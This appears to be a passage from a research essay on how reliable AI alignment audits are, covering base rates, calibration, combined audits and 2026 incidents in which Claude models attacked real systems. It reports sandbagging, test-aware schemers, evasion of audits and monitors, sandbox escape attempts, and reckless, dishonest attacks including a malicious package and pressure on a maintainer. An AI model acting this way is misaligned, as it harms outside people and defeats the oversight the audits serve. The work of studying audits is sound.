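A third reason is that a model may recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts, in which case collecting more transcripts does not help. Red teams have begun to build models with a related fault. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen misbehaviour that varies with oversight. The models lost little of their ability, and the researchers think the side effects would be unlikely to lead a developer to discard the model or investigate it closely. Including models like these in a game would make it a better test of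 the second premise.

Auditors can try to make their tests harder to recognise. Lim and Neo (2026) tried this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, starting from real sessions between programmers and an AI coding assistant. They cut each session partway through, gave the history to the model under audit, and had a second model play the user and supply the results of any commands. The auditor then steered the work towards a temptation, such as a colleague's login details in a nearby file after the user's own had stopped working. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits across three recent commercial models, three scenarios and 100 sessions.

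To measure realism, they had a judge model compare transcripts with 30 real ones and say which of each pair seemed more realistic.

| Transcript | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| **Real session** | 43% |
| **Audit continuing a real session** | 42% |
| **Audit with a scenario invented from scratch** | 29% |

The continuations should be judged against the real sessions, which scored 43%, and they came very close to that score. None of the audited models said outright that it was in a test, and a scan found possible suspicion in only 5 of the 900 audits, compared with 1 of the 100 real sessions.

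This is good evidence that invented scenarios are a large part of the problem, but it does not show that the models were unaware of the test. The scan could detect only suspicions that a model stated. The realism comparison covered continuations of only ten sessions. Its judge was an inexpensive model that also played the auditor, and a stronger model might have noticed signs that it missed. The history itself was a possible sign of a test, because a Claude model had written the assistant's side and none of the audited models was Claude.

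Realism also had a drawback, because the auditor sometimes steered so gently that the model never came across the login details. The audit then recorded good behaviour without having tested anything. Lim and Neo studied models without planted faults, so their results do not include a detection rate. Organisers would have to audit the same test-aware model organisms with both kinds of scenario to find out whether realistic ones catch more faulty models.

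### Why a real fault could be easier to find

The red team trains many of its models to hide their faults. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for AuditBench because models that confess freely are trivial to detect and poorly represent concealed misalignment. But some real faults may not be concealed. A model that learned to flatter users from a flawed reward would not have been deliberately trained to deny it, and might admit the habit when asked. Auditors can't count on this, though, because training that penalises visible misbehaviour could accidentally teach a model some concealment.

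A real model may also have to think in writing. Taylor's sandbaggers had learned directly when and how to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A current model that decided to sandbag would probably have to work out which tasks to fail and how to fail them plausibly, and an auditor might be able to read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues assumed that a model can sandbag without such reasoning, but they consider this assumption too cautious for today's systems. The auditing agent did much better with clinical models that mentioned their bias when they acted on it, which supports the idea that written reasoning helps auditors.

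Taylor and colleagues also suspect that their sandbaggers had little understanding of themselves as deceptive, because these models had only learned to imitate a weaker one. Probes for deception might work better on a model that internally represents what it is doing. The trial game's cruder sandbagger, trained on the answers of a model told to underperform, was easier to catch with such methods, though one model is weak evidence.

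These considerations apply to different faults, so they do not simply cancel out. The second premise is plausible for an accidental fault that neither the developer nor the model has tried to hide. It is much less plausible for a capable model that recognises tests and conceals its aims, which is the case that worries developers most. A lower bound from one game might therefore not hold for sabotage, even if it holds for flattery.

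### Carrying a result over to a new kind of model

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) report what happened when auditors moved from one kind of AI to another. In six rounds, a red team supplied pairs of models, one clean and one faulty, and the blue team had to identify the faulty model in each pair. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The first two rounds used image classifiers. In one, the faulty models labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The best method distorted the pictures slightly and measured how each model reacted. It never revealed the triangle, but it picked out the faulty model 82% of the time, and 100% of the time when the blue team had a hint that the poisoned training data contained too many trucks.

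The blue team found few ways to apply its image methods to language models in the later rounds. It extracted one model's secret instructions without help, but in the other language rounds it relied mostly on hints. One model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases, and the hint was to ask it for a story about a person with cancer. The model tended to give such stories a happy ending. An auditor of a real model would have no one to provide such hints.

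In that round, the red team also accidentally revealed which model was faulty. It had trained that model by attaching extra components that the clean model lacked, so the blue team could tell the two apart by inspecting their structure. Balappanawar and colleagues regard the failure of methods to transfer as an important result in itself. The 82% rate does not indicate how the same team would perform on a language model, even under the same rules.

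Organisers can measure some of this loss before a developer relies on the audit. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models that acquired the same quirk in many different ways. Organisers could also withhold one or more ways of producing faults from tool development, preferably ways devised by a second red team. If an audit caught 90% of models made in familiar ways and 60% of those made in an unfamiliar one, the developer could estimate how much performance can fall when the origin of the fault changes. The fall could be larger for a real fault, because red teams build their faults on purpose and check that they work.

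## What one verdict says about one model

A developer with a new model wants to know how likely that model is to be faulty. Bayes' rule gives that probability from the verdict, the audit's error rates and the base rate of faulty models. No auditing game provides that base rate.

### From error rates to a probability

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, one faulty model for every nine clean ones. The verdict then changes the odds by multiplication:

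odds of a fault after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

A verdict's likelihood ratio is the rate at which the auditor gives that verdict on faulty models divided by the rate at which it does so on clean ones. The ratio is *d*/*f* for a flag and (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) for a clean verdict, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate.

Suppose an audit detects 90% of faulty models and flags 20% of clean ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a clean verdict has one of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. With a base rate of 10%, the odds that a model is faulty start at 1:9. A flag raises them to 4.5:9, a probability of 33%, and a clean verdict lowers them to 0.125:9, a probability of about 1.4%.

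Counting models gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, the audit flags 90 of the faulty ones and 180 of the 900 clean ones, so a third of the flagged models are faulty. It passes 10 faulty models and 720 clean ones, so about 1.4% of the passed models are faulty.

At a base rate of 1%, a flag from the same audit raises the probability that the model is faulty to only about 4%, because there are 99 clean models for every faulty one.

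A developer who plans to release models that pass should care most about the miss rate. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would cut the probability after a pass from 1.4% to 0.14%, while cutting false positives from 20% to 5% would hardly change it. Fewer false positives would matter more after a flag, raising the probability from 33% to 67%, while better detection would hardly change it.

### When the detection rate is uncertain

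The three saboteurs caught in Treutlein's game show only that the detection rate is at least 37%. If the true rate were 37%, with false positives still at 20%, a clean verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 0.63/0.8 = 0.79. It would lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 8%.

The false-positive rate is uncertain too. At the upper bound of 78% from the same game, a clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of nearly 3 and would raise the probability of a fault to about 24%. The transcripts make this implausible for Bowman's audit, but the counts alone do not rule it out.

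A Bayesian would average over the possible detection rates instead of using the lowest plausible one. If all rates seemed equally likely before the game, the average after three detections in three trials is 80%, from (detections + 1) / (trials + 2) = 4/5. The average miss rate is then 20%, so a clean verdict lowers the probability from 10% to 2.7%.

The 8% and the 2.7% differ because most of the detection rates compatible with the result are well above 37%, and those higher rates affect the average but not the bound. The average is the right figure for a developer who accepts the prior and is making a single decision, because the chance of missing one faulty model is the average miss rate.

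The bound is more appropriate when the audit has to convince someone who doesn't share that prior. A sceptic whose prior was equivalent to having seen one detection and three misses would, after the game, put the average detection rate at 57% and the probability of a fault after a pass at 5.6%. The bound is also safer when a developer will rely on the same audit for many releases. With an average miss rate of 20%, the chance of missing two faulty models in a row is 6.7%, higher than the 4% given by squaring 20%, because if the audit is worse than expected, it is worse for both models.

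### Polygraph screening

Lie detectors are the classic example of a test that is less useful than it looks once the base rate is considered. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) reviewed the evidence on using polygraphs to screen government employees, particularly in the Department of Energy's laboratories. It calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took the test.

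| Test setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict, to catch most spies** | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| **Lenient, to limit false alarms** | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 0.08% |

The calculation favored the polygraph by assuming an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median in 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86, and the committee expected worse performance in real screening.

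The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be 99.9% accurate. Passing the test lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%, so a pass is very weak evidence that someone is not a spy. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among officials in several agencies that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion, and it warned that this belief could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

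The committee also found that the ratio of false alarms to detections depends far more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy or cut-off. If a polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.80 and is set to catch half of all liars, a criminal suspect who was 50% likely to be guilty before the test has an 81% chance of being guilty after failing it. In a workforce with one spy per thousand people, someone who fails the same test has a 0.4% chance of being a spy. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees. The Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

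Auditing games have a high base rate, more like the criminal investigations than the workforce. Three of Treutlein's five models were saboteurs. At that base rate, a flag from the audit that catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones would be right 87% of the time. A developer who assumed the same reliability for a flag on its next model would greatly overestimate it if only 1% of such models were faulty.

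Medical screening can tolerate many false alarms because doctors have a more accurate second test, and the committee pointed out that the polygraph had no such test. Alignment auditors can often follow up a flag by checking the transcripts for real sabotage, and a flag backed by an unmistakable example should get a much higher likelihood ratio than the average flag. But developers have less reason to investigate a model that passes, so follow-up catches few of the misaligned models that an audit misses.

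### The missing base rate

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 keeps its "prior expectations" separate from its alignment assessment, as Bayes' rule requires. The expectations rest on experience with earlier models, the incentives created by training, and researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. According to METR's review, Anthropic concludes that a model trained in the usual way is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

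The company gives no number in that claim, and readers could reasonably take "relatively unlikely" to mean 1% or 20%. A clean verdict from the example audit would lower 1% to 0.13% and 20% to 3%. In a later risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again gave no number when it stated its belief that the model had no such goals.

Experience with earlier models is the most direct evidence about the base rate, but a developer has few earlier models. If 20 had all been clean, the 95% upper bound on the base rate would still be 14%, assuming somebody would have noticed any fault. If a fault had only a 50% chance of being noticed, the bound would double to 28%.

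*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly corrects the number of failures an audit finds by dividing it by the probability of detecting each one. If that probability is unknown, the raw count gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the systems are. The paper also describes how alignment as measured by audits could stay level while true alignment collapsed, if larger models were better at evading audits. A long run of clean audits is therefore weaker evidence about a model that is more capable than all the earlier ones. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis of a later Anthropic risk report, the company's case assumes that its earlier models behave alike because it trained them in similar ways.

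A developer can also count the same evidence twice. If it believes its earlier models were clean because they passed its audit, a blind spot in that audit makes its base rate estimate too low and the new verdict too reassuring. Evidence from a different source, such as long use without incident, partly avoids this problem.

Informed people disagree partly because they are estimating different things. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming, meaning they will seek power and plot against their creators. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Both views could be true, since the first concerns more capable models.

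They also disagree about how to interpret the absence of evidence. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues for a lower estimate partly because the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed no traces of scheming, even though nobody had trained that reasoning to look harmless. This is a good reason to lower the estimate for models that need to reason in writing to scheme, but a weaker one for models that don't.

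Even for one model, the base rate depends on the fault. The National Research Council expected unauthorised disclosure of secrets to be far more common than espionage among employees, and a language model is likewise much more likely to flatter its users than to sabotage its developer. An auditor who reports on both faults should give a separate base rate for each.

Readers won't agree on a base rate, so auditors can report the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own base rates. The table lists these ratios for the example audit, with an added column for the 37% detection rate.

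| Reader's base rate | After a flag | After a clean verdict | After a clean verdict if detection is only 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 4% | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| **10%** | 33% | 1.4% | 8% |
| **25%** | 60% | 4% | 21% |
| **50%** | 82% | 11% | 44% |

A developer could report that a clean verdict multiplies the odds of this kind of fault by 0.125 at the estimated detection rate, and by 0.79 at the lowest rate consistent with the games' results. Readers can use both figures whatever base rate they assume, but they have to accept that the faults in the games are about as hard to find as the faults they are worried about.

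### Combining different audits

A developer can reduce the miss rate by running two audits and treating the model as flagged if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, two audits that each detect 80% of faulty models will together detect 96%, because both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both audits miss the same faulty models, detection stays at 80%.

For cases in between, let *q* be the miss rate of each audit and *ρ* the correlation between their misses:

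probability that both miss = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.5, both audits miss 12% of faulty models, and combined detection is 88%.

False alarms accumulate as well. If two independent audits each flag 20% of clean models, at least one of them will flag 36%. The rule also treats one flag the same as two, although they support very different conclusions. With two independent audits at the example error rates, one flag and one pass give a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5 × 0.125 = 0.56, which lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 6%. Two flags raise it from 10% to 69%.

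The developer could instead run the second audit only on models that the first one flags, and hold back only those that fail both. The National Research Council calls this serial testing. If the two audits' results were independent, it would cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 4%, but it would also reduce the share of faulty models caught from 80% to 64%.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that although no single method is reliable enough, half a dozen largely independent ones should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in early human-level systems. To escape detection, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and also tell real opportunities from tests.

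Combining audit methods helps less when some faulty models can evade all of them. Six independent methods that each detect half of faulty models would together detect 98%. If one faulty model in ten could evade all six, perhaps because it recognises every artificial test, each method could still detect half of faulty models overall, but the six together would detect only 89%. Adding more methods that the same models can evade could never raise that above 90%.

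Two methods are more plausibly independent when they use different evidence, such as training data for one and conversations for the other. Petri and Bowman were not independent, because Bowman could not have found sabotage that Petri had not provoked.

Organisers can check for shared blind spots by running every method on the same faulty models and counting the models that all of the methods miss. To show that two audits jointly miss at most 4% of faulty models, organisers would need to test 74 faulty models and find none that both audits miss. Multiplying the two audits' separate miss rates would avoid this work, but it assumes that their misses are independent, which is what needs to be shown.

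### Auditing the same model again

Repeating the same audit is the weakest way to combine audits, because whatever caused the first miss may cause the next. The National Research Council considered the case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years. If he had taken three polygraph tests of the kind the bureau later used, they would probably not have caught him before he did considerable damage. Even if the tests were independent and each caught 20% of spies, as in the lenient setting above, he would have had a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing all three.

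Repeating an audit also produces more false alarms. If an audit flags 20% of clean models, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of flagging a clean model at least once. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports on its own system over 12 rounds. Raising the flagging threshold to account for the number of audits kept false alarms under control but delayed the detection of some misreporting. A simulated company that knew the audit dates escaped detection by reporting honestly on those dates and misreporting on the others.

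A more serious problem arises when a developer responds to a flag by patching the model and auditing it again. Suppose the patches leave the fault in place. If each audit independently misses the fault 10% of the time, the model passes at least one of five audits with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Patches that remove the symptoms the auditor noticed make later audits more likely to miss the fault. If the miss rate rose by ten percentage points with each audit, from 10% to 50%, the model would pass at least once with probability 85%.

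If the developer releases the model once it passes an audit, the earlier flags still count as evidence. The table uses the example audit and a base rate of 10%, and assumes the patches changed nothing and the results were independent.

| Flags before the first pass | Probability that the model is faulty |
|---|---|
| **0** | 1.4% |
| **1** | 6% |
| **2** | 22% |
| **3** | 56% |
| **4** | 85% |

The later figures are probably too high for a real audit, because a harmless oddity that causes one false alarm may also cause the next three. A patch that removed the fault would lower these figures too. But a developer who reports only the final pass encourages readers to use the first row when a later one may apply.

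*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which 90% of the available training methods produce misaligned models, and a test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. If the developer trains a model to pass the test, the model will probably learn to evade it, according to the essay, and the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and trains a new one from scratch with another randomly chosen method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. The prior odds of alignment are 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 9, which gives even odds regardless of the number of attempts.

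A commenter objected that real methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the methods work or that none do. The average is still 10%, but the first model to pass now has only a 35% chance of being aligned, because if no method works, the developer will keep retraining until a misaligned model passes by luck. Each failure should therefore also raise the developer's estimate of the base rate.

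Real developers fall somewhere between patching and starting afresh, because they learn from each failure and change the training. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that every round selects slightly for models that evade the audit. It considers it plausible that thousands of rounds would do little harm if the developer has a full set of excellent methods, but says a handful could be harmful if there are only two or three. If many rounds are needed, it recommends introducing new methods late in the process. Selection in earlier rounds does not weaken a pass on a method those rounds didn't use, so that pass can keep the likelihood ratio measured in the auditing games.

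## Whether auditors' stated confidence is accurate

An auditor's credence that a model is faulty gives a developer more information than a yes-or-no verdict, because a 60% suspicion and a 97% suspicion may call for different decisions. The credence is useful only if it is accurate, and organisers cannot check that with a single model. If an auditor gives a model a 60% chance of being faulty, the auditor isn't proved wrong whether the model turns out to be faulty or not. Organisers have to compare many credences with the correct answers.

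### Calibration and discrimination

An auditor is well calibrated if about 70% of the models it gives a 70% credence of being faulty are in fact faulty, and likewise for other credences. Calibration is separate from discrimination, and an auditor can have either without the other. An auditor with good discrimination gives higher credences to faulty models than to clean ones.

Suppose ten of 50 models are faulty. An auditor who knows this proportion but never looks at the models can give each one a 20% probability of being faulty. These credences are perfectly calibrated but don't help a developer choose which models to release. Another auditor gives 99% to all ten faulty models and 90% to all 40 clean ones. This auditor separates the two groups perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because none of the models given 90% is faulty. A developer who took these credences literally would hold back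 all 50 models.

Poor calibration is the easier problem to repair. Once organisers had seen the second auditor's results, they could tell the developer to treat 99% as a flag and 90% as a pass, but they could not derive a similar rule from 50 identical credences.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of credences with a single number. It is the average squared difference between each credence *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a faulty model and 0 for a clean one:

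Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect auditor scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. In the example, the auditor who never looked at the models scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.65 scored by the auditor who separated them perfectly. Because the score mixes calibration with discrimination, organisers should also report how well the auditor ranked the models. One way is to pair each faulty model with each clean one and report the share of pairs in which the auditor gave the faulty model the higher credence, counting ties as half. This share is 50% for the auditor who never looked and 100% for the one who separated the models perfectly. The accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs measures the same thing.

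### The sandbagging team's credences

In the sandbagging game, the blue team gave an overall credence for each of the five models in both phases, so anyone can calculate the team's Brier scores.

| Model | Truth | Phase one credence | Squared error | Phase two credence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baobab** | Clean | 92% | 0.85 | 92% | 0.85 |
| **Cedar** | Sandbagging | 25% | 0.56 | 96% | 0.00 |
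| **Maple** | Clean | 91% | 0.83 | 49% | 0.24 |
| **Oak** | Sandbagging | 93% | 0.00 | 49% | 0.26 |
| **Yew** | Clean | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.90 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.63** | | **0.45** |

The team would have done much better in both phases by giving every model a 50% chance of sandbagging. Its average credence that a model was sandbagging was 79% in phase one and 76% in phase two, although only 40% of the models were. It also ranked the models poorly. There were six possible pairs of a sandbagging model and a non-sandbagging one, and the team gave the sandbagging model the higher credence in two of them in phase one and in three and a half in phase two, counting a tie as half.

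Five models are too few to show that an auditor is well calibrated, but they can be enough to reveal severe overconfidence. In phase one, the team was at least 91% confident that each of four models was not clean, but three of them were clean. If those credences had been calibrated and the models independent, the chance of so many errors would have been about 1 in 700.

Bowman's credences in the overt-saboteur game were far better. He assigned a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model, so his Brier score was at most 0.10. But three correct answers do not show that he is right 97% of the time when he is 97% confident. An auditor who was right only 60% of the time at that level of confidence would still get all three right 22% of the time.

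### How the rules of a game can distort credences

Taylor and colleagues note that the blue team probably exaggerated its credences to improve its chance of winning. The limits for an outright win were 90% for sandbagging models and 50% for clean ones, so any credence in between was certain to fail, whether or not the model was sandbagging. A team that was actually 70% confident a model was sandbagging would therefore do best to report 90% or more.

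The credences for individual tasks suggest that the limits did influence the team. A model that sandbags on any task counts as sandbagging, so the overall credence should be at least as high as the credence for any single task. In phase two, the team put 60% on Maple sandbagging at tic-tac-toe and 60% on Oak sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles, but only 49% on each model sandbagging at all, just under the 50% limit.

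But exaggeration explains at most part of the failure. If the team had privately put only 50% on each of the four models it flagged in phase one and had reported that figure, its Brier score would still have been 0.31.

Organisers can remove the incentive to exaggerate by using a proper scoring rule, which gives auditors their best expected score when they report what they really think. The Brier score is one. If an auditor's honest credence is *p* and the reported credence is *q*, the expected score is:

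*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an auditor whose credence is *p* and who reports *q* expects to score *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The auditor cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An auditor whose credence for a model is 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.27 by reporting 95%. The organisers can still apply cut-offs to the reported credences afterwards.

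If only the best-scoring team wins a prize, auditors again have an incentive to exaggerate their confidence, because a bold guess is more likely to come first than a careful probability estimate. A scoring rule also has little effect on auditors who have stronger reasons to favour one answer, such as an employer eager to release the model.

The Brier score is not sensitive enough to differences between very small credences. If two auditors pass a faulty model, one with a 1% credence that it is faulty and the other with 0.1%, they score 0.98 and 0.998, although the second thought a fault ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, separates them better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the auditor gave to the true answer, so the first auditor scores 4.6 and the second 6.9. Organisers who want to test claims that a fault is very unlikely should probably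 use the logarithmic score.

### Credences formed at a different base rate

An auditor who is well calibrated in games can still be overconfident about a developer's next model. The auditor's confidence depends on both the audit evidence and the base rate they assumed, and a base rate that suits a game may be far too high for a new commercial model.

Bayes' rule can separate the strength of the evidence from the base rate of saboteurs. In the overt-saboteur game, 60% of the models were saboteurs, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A credence of 97% is odds of about 32 to 1, so the evidence must have multiplied the odds by 21.6. If only 1% of models were saboteurs, the odds would start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence would raise them to 0.22 to 1, a probability of 18%.

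This calculation assumes that the auditor started from the game's true base rate. Bowman probably did not know how many of the five models were saboteurs, so he may have started from another figure. The table shows what a credence of 97% becomes under different assumptions.

| Base rate the auditor assumed | If 10% of new models are faulty | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 71% | 18% | 2% |
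| **50%** | 78% | 25% | 3% |
| **20%** | 93% | 57% | 11% |

The table applies to an auditor whose evidence was only just strong enough to justify 97% credence in the game. Its figures don't estimate what Bowman would conclude about a real model, because he gave credences above 97% and the sabotage in his transcripts could outweigh a very low base rate.

Auditors can avoid ambiguity by stating the base rate they assumed alongside each credence. Organisers can also vary the share of faulty models from game to game without telling the auditors, and include some games with no faulty models. An auditor who stays calibrated across such games has shown some ability to adjust to different base rates.

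### What Anthropic concluded before its 2026 incidents

An audit of a released model can only be checked against what happens later. Several of Anthropic's models were involved in serious incidents in 2026, and the company had published its assessments of some of those models beforehand.

In its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model its best aligned so far by almost every available measure. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that its methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

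In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners. According to their *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. Anthropic again rated alignment risk as very low. It first gave the rating as "low" in the card's summary, then corrected this 16 days later to match the detailed section. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low.

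Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, repeated the company's "very low" rating for Fable 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

### What the models did and what the investigation found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents that happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

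In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after trying eight times to abandon a task it could not complete.

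Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

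The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. An explicit statement that the target was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

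Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards, but it acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### A wrong verdict or an unasked question

Anthropic's main explanation is that its auditors had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. They had looked for recklessness in other settings, and the June card includes a separate test for it, but its most serious form appeared under the conditions they had not tested.

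Even if other parts of the verdict were wrong, one could accept everything in the September assessment and still think the risk from Fable 5 had been very low. The "very low" rating concerned catastrophic harm, and none of the incidents was a catastrophe. They also happened when the models had been told to attack something and were running without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

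The claim that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 is easier to test. Anthropic has since built a simulated capture-the-flag task that can be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. In another set of tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 35% for Opus 4.8.

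These comparisons may exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic modelled the capture-the-flag task partly on what Mythos 5 had done. Their results are also mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs, more often than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 scored slightly better than Opus 4.8 on a new test of biased reasoning. Even with hindsight, an auditor who chose only the biased-reasoning test could have concluded that Mythos 5 was an improvement.

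Evidence from testing by the UK's AISI is less open to this objection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

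On balance, the comparison with Opus 4.8 was too broad. It may have been accurate for the situations Anthropic tested, but it failed in at least one important kind of situation they did not cover. A developer that relies on an audit has to count this as a miss, because choosing the scenarios is part of the audit. If auditors could excuse every miss by saying they had not tested the right situation, almost no audit would ever be counted as wrong.

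In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also lowered its confidence because of the incidents, rating the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". In June, it had corrected the same small difference in wording in the opposite direction. Neither rating is numerical, so nobody can say how large the change was or give either one a Brier score.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task and one without them. The audit's one faint warning was that the version without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

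A difference within the usual variation is weak evidence that two versions are equally safe. If the true decline equals one standard deviation of the random difference between two runs, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it only 26% of the time.

### Why later incidents are a biased record

An audit's accuracy is hard to calculate from its models' later behavior because the record of incidents is very incomplete. One reason is that somebody has to find each incident. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A developer that searched less thoroughly would have reported three incidents or none.

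Conspicuous misbehaviour is also more likely to be detected. An outsider may notice a break-in, but perhaps nobody will notice a model that slightly weakens the safety research it is helping with. The model's own reasoning may also mislead the people or systems checking it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

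If a developer holds back the models that an audit flags, nobody learns how they would have behaved in use, so false alarms also go unrecorded. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the audit passes 10 faulty models and 720 clean ones. If half of the faults come to light after release, the developer will see problems in 5 of 730 models, or 0.7%, when the true figure is 1.4%. It will learn nothing about the 270 flagged models, 180 of which were clean, so it can't calculate the detection rate or the false-positive rate.

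A model used by a few trusted partners also has fewer chances to cause an incident than one with millions of users, and good safeguards can prevent a faulty model from doing visible harm. But an incident attracts investigators, who may then find problems that they would also have found in other models if they had looked as hard.

The developer usually controls what outsiders can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions and has agreed to give METR much wider access for a separate investigation of the four incidents, but another developer might not be so open.

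### A public register of verdicts and outcomes

A public register could fill some of these gaps. Before each release, the developer would record which version of the model it had audited, which faults and conditions of use the audit covered, and its estimated probability of each kind of fault. Later it would add any incidents and when they were discovered, how widely people had used the model, and how thoroughly anyone had searched for problems. The register would also list models the developer held back after an audit. Corrections would stay visible next to the original entries, including changes of interpretation like Anthropic's between July and September.

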